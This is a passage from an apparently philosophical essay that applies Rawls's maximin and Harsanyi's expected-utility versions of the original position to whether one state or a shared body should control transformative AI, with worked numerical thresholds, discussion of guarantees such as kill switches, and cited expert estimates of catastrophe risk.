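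Neither belief is very plausible, since individual rulers make terrible mistakes and committees fail to act. But they show how much the choice depends on which outcomes the parties admit as possible. The parties could leave out the far-fetched ones, but calling an outcome too far-fetched to consider already requires a rough estimate of its probability. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, thought the parties should use probabilities openly and maximise expected utility.

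### Would the parties accept the difference principle?

Gustafsson argues, against Rawls, that the parties would reject the difference principle even if they had no idea how likely they were to be any particular person. He describes situations in which following the principle gives *everyone* worse prospects than they could have had, so a party can see that it is bad for them without knowing who they are.

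In his simplest case, Alice and Bob can have a well-being of 2 each, or they can toss a coin to decide who gets 5 and who gets 1. If we apply the difference principle only to how people end up, we must choose the safe option, because the toss always leaves one of them with 1. Yet both would prefer the toss, because it gives each of them an expected well-being of 3.

Rawls can avoid this result because his principle concerns people's *expectations*, and the coin toss gives both of them the better expectation. Gustafsson therefore constructs another case, in which they can change their minds:

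- Alice and Bob can share equally at the start and get 4 each.
- They can toss a coin instead, with 9 for the winner and 1 for the loser.
- After the toss, they can still decide to share equally, but they now get only 3 each.

Before the toss, each of them can expect ½ × 9 + ½ × 1 = 5 if they toss the coin and stick to the result. This is more than the 4 each would get by sharing at the start, so the difference principle favours the toss. Afterwards, the loser has 1 and would get 3 if they shared, so the principle now favours sharing, and both end up with 3. If they had foreseen this, they would have shared at the start and got 4. Either way, following the difference principle leaves them with less than the 5 each could have expected by sticking to the result of the toss.

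One could reply that they should make a plan before the toss and keep to it. Gustafsson answers that societies have no special moment for making such a plan. Societies rarely have an exact founding date, generations overlap, and Rawls wanted the original position to produce the same principles whenever someone enters it.

He also shows that the argument doesn't require the parties to be indifferent to risk. If we change the numbers so that the potential gain from the toss is much larger than the potential loss, only someone extremely averse to risk would refuse it.

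Alice and Bob could be two countries racing to build transformative AI. Sharing at the start avoids the losses of a race, which would leave less to divide afterwards. If the countries expect that the winner will have to share, they have no reason to race. But on Gustafsson's numbers, both would have better prospects if they raced and the winner kept the prize.

Gustafsson's argument is relevant to how countries should divide the gains from AI, but much less relevant to whether one of them should rule the others. He assumes that Alice and Bob have equal basic liberties throughout, because the difference principle applies only once these are secure. The loser of his coin toss is poorer than the winner but isn't under the winner's control, so the argument doesn't show that the parties would gamble on who controls AI.

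In *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019) defend Rawls against Gustafsson. They argue that Gustafsson begs the question in favour of utilitarianism, because he has to assume that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group. They also argue that his cases ignore the fairness constraints of the original position, which put impartiality before rationality.

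The charge of begging the question seems only partly fair. Gustafsson never adds one person's well-being to another's, as a utilitarian would, and assumes only that the parties would reject a principle that worsens everyone's expectations. But the loser of the toss might well ask why she should care about an expectation she no longer has. Gustafsson can reply that the loser would have chosen the toss herself, though Rawls's parties have to find principles that people can accept once they know how things turned out.

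Chung (2021), in *On Choosing the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, also argues that Gustafsson's case fails, and says it relies on counterintuitive results in a few contrived examples. Chung (2023) defends utilitarianism against the complaint that it sacrifices the worse-off, so Chung is not simply taking Rawls's side. The examples are certainly artificial, but a race with an uncertain winner and a prize that shrinks along the way is not especially strange in the case of AI.

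De Coninck and Van De Putte raise a different problem for Rawls. They prove that parties who use maximin can arrive at a version of the difference principle based on the worst outcome for anyone in any state of the world. But no original position argument of the kind they define can support the version Rawls prefers, which is based on each person's expectations.

Gustafsson's coin toss, which gives either Alice or Bob 5 and the other 1, shows why. A party behind the veil sees four possible results: 5, 1, 1 and 5. The party would see the same four numbers if Alice were certain to get 5 and Bob were certain to get 1. The version based on expectations treats these cases very differently, since Bob expects 3 in the first and 1 in the second, but a party who could be either person can't tell the cases apart. Similarly, a fair contest for control of AI and a guaranteed victory for one country could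 look identical from behind the veil, although most people would think the contest was fairer. De Coninck and Van De Putte suggest that a better model might treat ignorance about the world separately from ignorance about who one is.

### The strains of commitment

Rawls had another argument that doesn't depend on a list of possible disasters. The parties must keep their agreement whoever they turn out to be, so they can't in good faith agree to anything they couldn't live with. If they chose utilitarianism and then found out that they were slaves, because slavery happened to produce the most utility, they would hardly feel bound by the agreement. Rawls called the difficulty of keeping such an agreement the strains of commitment. His separate argument about publicity and self-respect also applies here, because people would find it very hard to keep their self-respect in a society that publicly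 justified their slavery by its benefits to others.

This argument suits the control of AI because control by a single country is certain to produce outsiders. Even if the most populous country were in charge, they would be more than four fifths of humanity. The parties therefore don't have to speculate about remote possibilities, and can ask whether a Bolivian who learned her nationality could sincerely accept another country having the final say. She couldn't sincerely accept it if that country were cruel to her.

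A generous controlling state is a harder case. Rawls thought a decent minimum income is not always enough to make an arrangement acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he worried about welfare states that guarantee a minimum but don't otherwise limit inequality. Once the poorest people have the minimum, the rest of society can get richer without helping them, and sometimes at their expense. Rawls expected the poorest to become resentful and discouraged, and to withdraw from politics because they no longer felt they had a stake in society.

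The same could happen to outsiders. Their income might be comfortable, but the state that controlled the AI would decide how much was enough, and its own citizens would have an interest in keeping the amount low. Poor people in a welfare state can at least vote against a cut, but a Bolivian could vote only in Bolivian elections, which might no longer decide very much.

The comparison is imperfect because Rawls was thinking of poor people living among richer fellow citizens. Bolivians would still have their own public life, in which they could be respected teachers, judges or footballers. People in small countries today don't seem to despair over the greater influence of larger countries. The strain would probably come less from being poorer than, say, Americans, and more from knowing that Americans could overrule any decision Bolivians made.

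Rawls was also concerned with stability, since people who resent an arrangement may not support it. Transformative AI might make resentment much less of a problem for the ruler, because a state policed by machines could remain secure however much the outsiders hated it. Rawls wanted stability to come from people accepting their institutions as just, so this kind of security would not have satisfied him. It would also make things worse for the outsiders, because fear of unrest is one of the few reasons a ruler has to listen to people without a vote.

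Shared control has its own strains. Imagine a mother whose child dies while a world council spends three years debating whether to release a medical AI system that a single state would have released immediately. She might find that very hard to accept, even if her country had a vote. People often accept collective decisions that go against them if they had a fair say, but only up to a point. And if shared control were much more likely than unipolar control to end in extinction, it would matter little that people could have lived with its rules. The strains of commitment give the parties a good reason to reject unipolar control only if shared control is reasonably likely to keep them alive.

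## Choosing by expected utility

Unlike parties who use maximin, parties who maximise expected utility can take into account that a disaster is much more likely under one arrangement than under another. In John Harsanyi's version of the original position, each party assumes an equal chance of being anyone and chooses the arrangement with the highest expected utility.

Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, used the idea four years before Rawls first published on the subject. The article is two pages long, and Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, note that the central argument takes up just a few lines.

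Harsanyi distinguished personal preferences from moral ones. An American who wants the United States to control AI because she is American has a personal preference. Her preference is moral if she instead makes a serious effort to choose as though she were equally likely to be anyone in the world.

If there are n people, her chance of being any one of them is 1/n. Let uᵢ(a) be the utility of person i under arrangement a. Then:

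expected utility of a = (1/n) × [u₁(a) + u₂(a) + … + uₙ(a)]

This is just the average utility, so parties who reason in this way choose whichever arrangement has the highest average. Suppose the world contains only three people:

| Arrangement | American | Nigerian | Bolivian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States controls AI | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The three countries share control | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

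Expected utility favours American control, although two of the three people do worse under it. Maximin favours shared control, because the worst-off person there gets 3. But if American control gave the American only 6, its average would fall to 3.33 and both rules would favour shared control.

To fill in a table like this, a party has to imagine living each person's life with that person's own tastes. In Harsanyi's example, whether a student dormitory should serve a lot of fish depends on whether the students like fish, not on whether you do. He thought we can compare people in this way because the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, though he admitted that our comparisons are often wrong. For AI, the parties would need to know how much a Bolivian minds having no say. This brings back Rawls's worry that people who have never had a say may have learned not to want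 one.

### A route without the veil

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued for adding up utilities without asking anyone to imagine being someone else. This argument rests on his "aggregation theorem". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives its three conditions, which apply to a fixed population and to options with uncertain results:

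1. The ranking of options by how good they are *for each person* obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. (One axiom is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.)
2. The ranking of options by how good they are *overall* obeys the same axioms.
3. If one option is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

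Harsanyi proved that, under these conditions, the overall ranking must match a sum of individual utilities. The theorem gives people who distrust veils of ignorance another reason to judge arrangements by their total or average utility. They only have to accept that everyone should be consistent about risk and that what is better for everyone is better overall.

The sum may be weighted, however, as Greaves acknowledges. Someone could count each American's utility ten times as heavily as each Bolivian's and still satisfy all three conditions. This is a serious gap when the question is whether nationality should matter. Later versions of the theorem close it by adding the condition that it makes no difference which person has which utility. The equal chances behind the veil also rule out unequal weights, provided that the parties can measure an American's gain and a Bolivian's loss on the same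 scale.

Some economists also doubt the condition about the overall ranking, including Peter Diamond in a 1967 comment on Harsanyi that Greaves cites. The sum of expected utilities can be the same for a fair lottery over who controls AI as for handing control to one country, so, like maximin, it doesn't reflect the difference in fairness between them.

The best-known objection comes from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, who deny that the utilities in the theorem have to measure welfare. These are "von Neumann–Morgenstern" utilities, which economists derive from the gambles a person would accept. Suppose a Bolivian's utility is set at 0 for being an oppressed outsider and 100 for being an insider. If she is indifferent between being a well-treated outsider for certain and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of being an insider and a 40 percent chance of being an oppressed outsider, then being a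 well-treated outsider has a utility of 60.

But her welfare as a well-treated outsider might be only 36 on the same scale, and she might accept that position because she dislikes gambling. The sum of people's utilities would then not be the sum of their welfare. In this example, each utility is ten times the square root of the welfare, so a small gain in welfare adds more to the sum of utilities if it goes to someone badly off. Ranking outcomes by that sum is prioritarianism, a rival to utilitarianism, so the theorem would not have established what Harsanyi wanted.

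Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing to act like a utilitarian while refusing to use the name. Greaves thinks this reply missed Sen's point, but she still defends Harsanyi and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Before decision theory, nobody had said exactly what it would mean for one improvement in a person's well-being to be twice as large as another, so on her view there was no independent, precise quantity that the utilities could fail to match.

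The parties can use the utilities to choose an arrangement whether or not those utilities also measure welfare, so the dispute matters little to them. It matters more to someone who wants to claim that the chosen arrangement produces the most welfare.

Rawls similarly objected that these utilities mainly reflect people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000 shows that they attach unusual importance to having $1,000. But the person might instead enjoy lotteries or be bad at arithmetic.

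### When unipolar control wins

Harsanyi never applied his model to control of AI, so this part is a reconstruction. The parties have to average over the people they could turn out to be and over the ways the controlling state could behave. To keep the formula short, suppose that the state treats outsiders either decently or badly, and give a catastrophe that kills everyone a utility of 0. Then let:

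- h be the insiders' share of humanity;
- q be the chance that the controlling state treats outsiders decently;
- I be the utility of an insider's life;
- D and B be the utility of an outsider's life with decent and with bad treatment;
- S be the average utility of a life under shared control;
- x and y be the chance of catastrophe under unipolar and under shared control.

An outsider can expect qD + (1 − q)B if there is no catastrophe. Unipolar control therefore has the higher expected utility if:

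(1 − x) × [hI + (1 − h)(qD + (1 − q)B)] > (1 − y) × S

If the parties don't know which state will lead, they can calculate the left side for each possible leader and weight each result by that state's chance of leading. If they think domination is bad even under a kind ruler, they should lower D.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that I is 100, S is 70, D is 60 and B is 10, and that the United States leads, so h is about 0.04. If both arrangements carry the same risk of catastrophe, shared control is better even when decent treatment is certain, because the average under unipolar control is then only 0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × 60 = 61.6.

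The parties could still prefer unipolar control if it is safer. Assuming it carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the table gives the risk that shared control would have to exceed for them to prefer unipolar control.

| Chance of decent treatment | Risk at which the two arrangements are equal |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 16 percent |
| 80 percent | 29 percent |
| 50 percent | 49 percent |

So the parties would accept a lot of extra risk to avoid a ruler they couldn't trust. But if they thought the ruler was very likely to be decent and a council was very likely to blunder into war, they would choose the ruler.

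The insiders' share matters less than one might expect. With an 80 percent chance of decent treatment, the break-even risk is 29 percent if the United States leads. It falls to 21 percent if China leads, because the insiders' share, h, is then 0.17, and rises to 32 percent if only a handful of officials really count as insiders. Making insiders twice as well off would lower it only from 29 to 24 percent, because Americans are such a small part of humanity that even enormous gains for them raise the average little.

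The average depends far more on how outsiders fare than on how insiders do. If there is no catastrophe, raising outsiders' chance of decent treatment from 80 to 90 percent adds 4.8 points to the average under unipolar control, while the insiders' lives contribute only 4 points in total. A party who maximises expected utility would therefore care a great deal about kill switches and other guarantees.

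Harsanyi's approach can be a strong argument for dispersing power, although people sometimes assume that it lets the strong do what they like as long as they enjoy it enough, while Rawls's rule protects the weak. In this case, the average is taken mostly over outsiders, so an arrangement that treats them badly scores badly.

### How much is more wealth or power worth?

Expected utility favours dispersing something especially strongly if people value each extra unit of it less than the one before. Bostrom and colleagues think power is like this, and that this is why most people would prefer certain power over their own life to a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives.

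If the value of power is the square root of the number of lives it covers, certain power over one life is worth 1, and a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives is worth 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32. The 10 percent chance would have to offer power over 100 lives to be equally attractive.

People might refuse the gamble only because their own life is special to them. One could test this by guaranteeing them power over their own life, then offering them either certain power over one stranger or a 10 percent chance of power over ten. Many people would presumably want neither. If so, the original example is better evidence of the importance of self-government than of the diminishing value of power.

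The diminishing value of wealth is much easier to establish. A thousand dollars that an American millionaire might not notice can change a Nigerian farmer's life. This is a reason to share the gains from AI, but it also makes unipolar control somewhat less frightening. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about consumers who want cheap meat, but also cares a little about animals. In a poor society, the planner might allow factory farming, but once the society is rich enough, even slight concern for animals is enough reason to discourage it. Similarly, a very rich state that cared only a little about Bolivians might still pay for excellent hospitals in Bolivia.

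Unlike income, power doesn't become easier to give away as a state gets richer. A state whose income grows a thousandfold can feed the world with a tiny fraction of it, but if it lets Bolivia veto a decision, it still doesn't get its way on that decision. So extreme wealth makes a state more likely to treat others generously, but no more likely to share control with them.

Some people also have aims beyond their own lives, and extra resources may not have diminishing value for those aims. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible to exist will think that twice the resources are about twice as good. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that humanity could eventually reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars if no other civilisation is in the way, which would provide enough resources for something like 10³⁵ human lives.

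Suppose ten states each have a different aim of this kind. A fair lottery for control of everything gives each aim a 10 percent chance of all the resources, while sharing guarantees each aim 10 percent of them. If value is linear in resources, the two options have the same expected value and there is no reason to insure against losing. The choice then depends on which arrangement wastes fewer resources and is less likely to end in catastrophe. Unipolar control would be the better choice if it were even slightly safer.

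Most people's aims are probably not all linear. Someone who wants her language and religion to survive could get nearly everything she wants from a small share of the resources, but would have a 90 percent chance of losing it all in the lottery. Parties who didn't know which kind of aim they had would prefer sharing, other things being equal, because it leaves people with linear aims no worse off in expectation and greatly helps everyone else.

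Linear value would be less attractive if it applied to people's own lives, because average utility would be the same whether one state's citizens had everything or everyone had an equal share. The parties would care only about the total. Harsanyi's rule protects outsiders from this only because people who already have a great deal gain little from more.

### Harsanyi against maximin

Harsanyi thought it irrational to let a choice depend entirely on a very unlikely disaster. He accepted that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but only when expected utility would lead to the same choices, or nearly the same ones.

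In one of Harsanyi's examples, a doctor has two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one of them. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover completely if treated. The other is dying of cancer and would live only a few more months even with the antibiotic. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle requires treating the cancer patient, who is worse off, but by common sense the antibiotic should go to the patient who would benefit more.

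Harsanyi wrote this in 1973, and Rawls replied in 1974, before it was published. In a passage of *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that Harsanyi quotes, Rawls objected that the criterion was never meant for doctors and their patients and "is a macro not a micro principle".

In a postscript, Harsanyi called the defence "singularly inept". A government that allocates medical resources can face the doctor's problem with several hundred thousand patients on each side. Harsanyi asked at what number of people morality would change if it depended on scale.

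Rawls's principles apply only to the basic structure of society, and a hospital policy doesn't become part of that structure by covering more patients. The question, though a good one, therefore partly misses his point. Control of transformative AI would very likely count as "macro" in Rawls's sense, so his defence, if it works, covers this case.

It is easy to invent a counterexample to Rawls at this level. Suppose one way of controlling AI would lead to cures for most diseases, but the world's poorest group would not benefit from them and would be very slightly poorer than under an arrangement without the cures. It is hard to believe that this small difference in income should always decide which arrangement to choose.

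In another article that year, a reply to the economists Alexander and Musgrave, Rawls (1974) described the parties' aversion to risk "as a consequence, not as an assumption". They are cautious because they are choosing once, for their whole lives, and have to be able to live with the result, not because they are timid by temperament.

The utilities can reflect much of this caution. In the earlier example, an outsider's life under a bad ruler was still worth 10. If that life were terrible enough to be worth −1,000, the average under unipolar control would drop to about 11, even with a 95 percent chance of decent treatment. Shared control would then have the higher average unless its risk of catastrophe was above 85 percent. Harsanyi's parties can therefore fear servitude almost as much as Rawls's do, but they would still accept a small enough risk of it.

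They might also trade away liberty. Harsanyi suggested that poor countries often can't start economic growth without concentrating power in the government and perhaps curtailing some civil liberties. He asked what right a philosopher had to tell them that no amount of growth could justify this. A state could make the same case for ruling outsiders for twenty years while its AI cured their diseases. Rawls's parties would normally refuse this trade, because they put liberty before income.

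Harsanyi's parties would have to consider the offer. But the state promising the cures and saying how soon it would give up power would probably be the same one that wants to rule, so the parties should allow for this when they estimate the chance of decent treatment.

### Are the parties equally likely to be anyone?

Harsanyi gave two justifications for assigning an equal chance of being each person. One is the principle of indifference, under which we treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The other is the moral argument that equal chances give everyone's interests the same weight.

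Rawls agreed that if parties in complete ignorance use probabilities, it is reasonable to assign equal ones, but he objected to using any probabilities without evidence. Harsanyi thought it was impossible to avoid using them. Suppose you can have $100 if a certain candidate wins the election, or $100 if she loses. If you choose the first bet, you are treating her chance of winning as at least a half, even if you never thought about it. Harsanyi said that people who use maximin likewise act as though the worst outcome were certain, or nearly so.

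His point also applies to AI. If the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent under unipolar control and 20 percent under shared control, as earlier, a party who chose shared control would be putting the chance of decent treatment at no more than about 94 percent. But we can infer this from the choice only if the party is already maximising expected utility. Harsanyi believed that a few compelling axioms require every rational person to choose as if they were doing so, while Rawls's parties may have other reasons, such as whether they could keep the agreement.

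The principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how the parties divide up the possibilities, and their ignorance alone gives them no basis for choosing one division over another. If they consider only whether they will be an insider or an outsider, their chance of being an insider is one half. If they consider the 193 members of the United Nations, their chance of belonging to the leading country is about 0.5 percent. If they consider individual people and the United States leads, it is about 4 percent.

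The moral justification does, because it is people's interests that deserve equal weight. This makes it the better justification, but the equal chances are then no longer a rational person's estimate under uncertainty. Someone who doubts that morality is about weighing interests could say that Harsanyi's premises already contain much of his conclusion.

The moral justification also applies only to who the parties are. It can't be used to set the probability that the ruler is decent or that a council causes a catastrophe, because treating these outcomes as being as likely as not wouldn't give anyone's interests more equal weight. The principle of indifference doesn't help either, because the probabilities it gives depend on how the possibilities are divided. The chance of a kind ruler is one half if the ruler can be kind or cruel, but one quarter if the ruler can be kind, neglectful, greedy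 or murderous. The parties need evidence to estimate these probabilities, and they have very little.

Even with perfect numbers, Harsanyi's method would not produce an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Rawls's original position represents a general agreement among the members of a society, whereas earlier accounts relied on the judgment of a single person. Harsanyi's observer is also a single person. A Bolivian who ends up under a cruel ruler could say that she never promised to accept the result, and that the low chance of this outcome is no comfort to her.

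Harsanyi replied that if our ancestors had really been in the original position, anyone who was not the worst-off could also object to an ancestor who had voted to give the worst-off too much priority. If maximin had led the parties to reject a slightly risky arrangement, billions of people could ask why they had to do without the medicines it would have provided. Both complaints seem reasonable, which suggests that an arrangement can't be ruled out just because someone could complain about it. The strength of the complaint and the number of people who have it also matter.

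### Totals instead of averages

If the number of people is the same under every arrangement, the parties will rank the arrangements the same way whether they maximise average or total utility, because the total is the average multiplied by the number of people. But control of AI could affect how many people ever live, especially through the risk of extinction.

How long the arrangement of control lasts determines whether adding up utility across all future generations makes preventing extinction overwhelmingly important, as many people think it does. Suppose that 10 billion people live during a first period and, if there is no catastrophe, another 990 billion live later. Suppose also that everyone's life would be half as good under unipolar control as under shared control.

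If the parties represented only the first 10 billion people and unipolar control carried a 5 percent risk of extinction, they would choose it only if the risk under shared control was above 52.5 percent. If they instead added up the utility of all 1,000 billion people, and control returned to normal after the first period, the loss from unipolar control would affect only 1 percent of those people. The parties would then choose unipolar control if the risk of extinction under shared control was more than about half a percentage point higher.

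But if unipolar control is permanent, all 1,000 billion people have lives half as good, and the figure goes back to 52.5 percent. So totals give the parties a strong reason to accept a safer ruler only if the rule is temporary. A promise to hand back power after the dangerous period would be extremely valuable to them if they could believe it, and a ruler who wanted their support would have every reason to make it.

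An arrangement can also have higher total welfare just because it creates more people. If unipolar control led to three times as many lives, each half as good, its total would be 50 percent higher.

The controlling state could even change the insiders' share of the population. If it created about 190 billion digital citizens with excellent lives, that share would rise from 4 to 96 percent. Its rule would then look very good on both the total and the average, even if it had done nothing for outsiders such as Bolivians.

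## One example in which the two rules part and meet

Applying both rules to the illustrative numbers below makes the parties' choice easier to follow. Utility runs from 0, for a catastrophe that kills everyone, to 100.

| Arrangement | If there is no catastrophe | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar control | The leader is decent | 90 | 80 |
| Unipolar control | The leader is domineering | 90 | 15 |
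| Unipolar control with guarantees | The guarantee holds | 85 | 70 |
| Unipolar control with guarantees | The guarantee fails | 85 | 15 |
| Shared control | (one outcome) | 65 | 65 |

Insiders are 4 percent of humanity, as they would be if the United States led. The table is more favorable to unipolar control than the invented numbers used earlier, because outsiders do better under a decent leader (80) than under shared control (65). Perhaps the leader acts quickly and shares generously, while a council would take longer to agree.

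### The thresholds for expected utility

As before, q is the chance that the leader is decent. Leaving catastrophe aside, the expected utility of unipolar control is:

0.04 × 90 + 0.96 × [80q + 15(1 − q)] = 18 + 62.4q

Shared control is worth 65, so unipolar control is better if q is above 47 ÷ 62.4, or about 0.75. The parties would want odds of at least three to one that the leader will be decent. If China led and insiders were 17 percent of humanity, unipolar control would be worth 27.75 + 53.95q, and the threshold would fall to 0.69.

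Adding the same risk of catastrophe to both arrangements leaves the threshold at 0.75, whether that risk is 1 percent or 30 percent, because it shrinks both values by the same proportion. Risk affects the threshold only if it differs between the arrangements.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent under shared control and 5 percent under unipolar control. Unipolar control is then better if:

0.95 × (18 + 62.4q) > 0.80 × 65

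The right side is 52, so q must be above about 0.59. With the risks reversed, the condition is 0.80 × (18 + 62.4q) > 0.95 × 65, so q must be above about 0.95. A party who is 80 percent sure of a decent leader should therefore accept unipolar control in the first case and refuse it in the second.

### Maximin on the same numbers

If catastrophe is impossible, the worst outcome is 15 under unipolar control and 65 under shared control. Maximin therefore favours shared control at any q below 1, even 0.999, but this result changes once the parties accept that everyone might die.

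| Where catastrophe is possible | Expected utility favours unipolar control if q is above | Maximin favours |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.75 | Shared control, unless q is 1 |
| Under both, with equal risk | 0.75 | Neither (both have a worst outcome of 0) |
| Under both: 20 percent shared, 5 percent unipolar | 0.59 | Neither |
| Under both: 5 percent shared, 20 percent unipolar | 0.95 | Neither |
| Only under shared control, at 20 percent | 0.54 | Unipolar control |
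| Only under unipolar control, at 5 percent | 0.81 | Shared control |

The ties are the realistic cases, and the parties would need leximin or something like it to break them.

The choices can also be reversed. If catastrophe is possible only under shared control and q is 0.3, someone using maximin picks the single leader and someone using expected utility picks shared control.

### What an unreliable guarantee is worth

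In the table, guarantees cost everyone something even when they hold. Dividing model weights between countries and installing kill switches would presumably slow the leader down, so outsiders get 70 instead of the 80 they could have had from a decent leader without guarantees. If f is the chance that the guarantee fails, the arrangement is worth:

0.04 × 85 + 0.96 × [70(1 − f) + 15f] = 70.6 − 52.8f

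If catastrophe risk is equal, this exceeds 65 when f is below 5.6 ÷ 52.8, or about 10.6 percent. Maximin, again leaving catastrophe aside, rules out the arrangement if there is any chance of failure, because the worst outcome is then 15.

The record of states' promises to help each other in war is the closest thing to evidence on whether a failure rate below 10.6 percent is realistic. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found that states keep these promises about 75 percent of the time. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to cover 1816 to 2003 and found a rate of only 50 percent. Unipolar control with guarantees is worth 57.4 at a 25 percent failure rate and 44.2 at a 50 percent failure rate, both well short of 65.

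The comparison isn't perfect. An alliance requires a government to send its soldiers to die for another country, while a guarantee to outsiders mostly requires the leader to leave them alone, which sounds easier. But unlike a government that abandons an ally, a state that dominates the world doesn't have to worry about who will help it next time.

The political scientists Nieman and Gibler found that democracies are no more likely than other states to keep their word to allies, once you account for how threatening their surroundings are. A risky environment does predict broken promises, and the arrival of transformative AI could easily create such an environment.

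An unreliable guarantee may still be better than none. If q is 0.5, unipolar control without guarantees is worth 49.2, so a guarantee that fails a quarter of the time adds about 8 points. But if q is above about 0.84, even a perfect guarantee makes unipolar control worth less in this table.

The limit of 10.6 percent is less demanding than it looks, because a decent leader would presumably keep its promises anyway. The guarantee fails only if the leader is domineering and gets around it. If q is 0.75, the parties can accept a guarantee that a domineering leader would defeat up to 42 percent of the time, since 0.25 × 0.42 is about 0.106. If q is 0.5, they can accept one that such a leader would defeat only up to 21 percent of the time. An imperfect kill switch might therefore be good enough for a leader who is probably trustworthy, but not for one who probably isn't.

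Differences in catastrophe risk also matter. If the risk is 5 percent under the guaranteed state and 20 percent under shared control, the parties can tolerate a failure rate of up to 30 percent. They would then accept the guarantee if states keep 75 percent of their promises, but not if they keep only 50 percent. If the risks are reversed, even a perfect guarantee is not enough, because it is worth only 0.80 × 70.6, or 56.5, against 61.75 for shared control.

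### When the rules agree

If we set catastrophe aside, both rules favor shared control over unguaranteed unipolar control when q is below 0.75, and both favor unipolar control when q is exactly 1. They differ only when q is between 0.75 and 1.

The two rules agree at q = 1 because one option *dominates* the other, meaning it is at least as good for everyone in every possible case and better for someone in at least one. When the leader is certain to be decent, insiders get 90 and outsiders get 80, so nobody would be better off with 65. A guarantee that can't fail gives people 85 or 70, which is also better than 65 for everyone. A party can choose a dominant option without knowing any probabilities or having any view about risk.

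Shared control never dominates in this table, because insiders always do better under a single state. It could dominate under the strong assumptions that ordinary citizens of the leading state gain nothing from its lead, its officials gain no more than they would under shared control, and outsiders don't benefit from a decent leader.

In a 2023 defence of utilitarianism, Chung tried to use dominance to settle the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi. If utilitarianism makes everyone better off than Rawls's principles do, the parties can choose it without first agreeing on whether to use maximin or expected utility.

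In Chung's model, two groups of people choose how long to work. One group earns β times as much per hour as the other. A person's well-being is the square root of their income plus their leisure time. The government taxes the more productive group and gives the money to the other.

- A utilitarian government maximises total well-being, and sets the tax rate at (β − 1) ÷ 2β.
- A Rawlsian government maximises the income of the poorer group. Several tax rates achieve this, and Chung assumes that it picks the highest of them, (β − 1) ÷ β, which is twice the utilitarian rate.

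If β is greater than 3, both groups are better off under the utilitarian government. The other government's higher tax discourages the productive group from working, so there is less money to hand over.

This result doesn't hold. Shibata and Wiens (2025) point out in *Utilitarianism does not dominate* that Chung's Rawlsian government chooses an inefficient tax rate when it could choose an efficient one. When β = 3, the Rawlsian rate is 67 percent and the utilitarian rate is 33 percent, but Chung's formulas make the poorer group exactly as well off under either. A Rawlsian government could therefore halve the tax without hurting the group it is supposed to prioritize.

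The other error is worse. Chung assumes that nobody can work less than zero hours, but at β = 3 the formulas put the poorer group's working time at minus a quarter of an hour. Shibata and Wiens show that the main result no longer holds once negative hours are ruled out.

Dominance is a sound principle, but it is very hard to find a real choice that it settles. In the case of control of AI, even a one in a thousand chance of a domineering leader means that unipolar control no longer dominates, so the parties still have to choose a rule.

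### How large is the risk of catastrophe?

The risks of 5 and 20 percent are invented, but they are within the range some experts give for AI as a whole. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports on a survey by the research group AI Impacts. In December 2024, the researchers who answered its general question gave a median chance of 10 percent, and a mean of 18.3 percent, that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5 percent a year earlier. Only about 10 percent of the people invited replied, so these figures may not represent the field.

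Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a 15 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome in its race model.

Other forecasters give much lower figures. The median expert surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid. The figures for 2050 are 1 and 5 percent. Since most people could survive such a catastrophe, the chance of reaching 0 on the table's scale should be lower still.

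The word "catastrophe" covers very different things in this literature. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, includes events that kill more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so its figures are not probabilities of extinction. The experts thought that five kinds of risk, including the centralisation of power, each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing such an event within five years, even with practical measures to reduce them.

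The bigger problem is that none of these surveys included a question about how the risk depends on who controls AI. The thresholds depend on that, and hardly at all on the average risk. The nearest substitute is the gap between the risks under slow and rapid progress. If shared control turned into a race and had the 10 percent risk, while a single state could go slowly and had the 2 percent risk, the threshold for q would be 0.67. If the single state rushed ahead instead and the risks were reversed, it would be 0.85. Even taken at face value, the forecasts don't show which form of control is riskier.

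People who study this don't agree much about it either. *Should there be just one western AGI project* concludes that merging the Western projects might increase or decrease racing between the United States and China. Forethought thinks an international project could pool resources and get further ahead of its competitors than an American one could, which would give it more time to pause. If so, adding members could make a project safer, provided they didn't lose the extra time to disagreements.

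### What evidence could settle

The insiders' share of humanity is easy to look up, but raising it from 4 to 17 percent lowers the threshold by only 0.06. Engineers could test at least part of a guarantee, for instance by paying people to try to defeat a kill switch, but they could not test whether a government would respect the guarantee.

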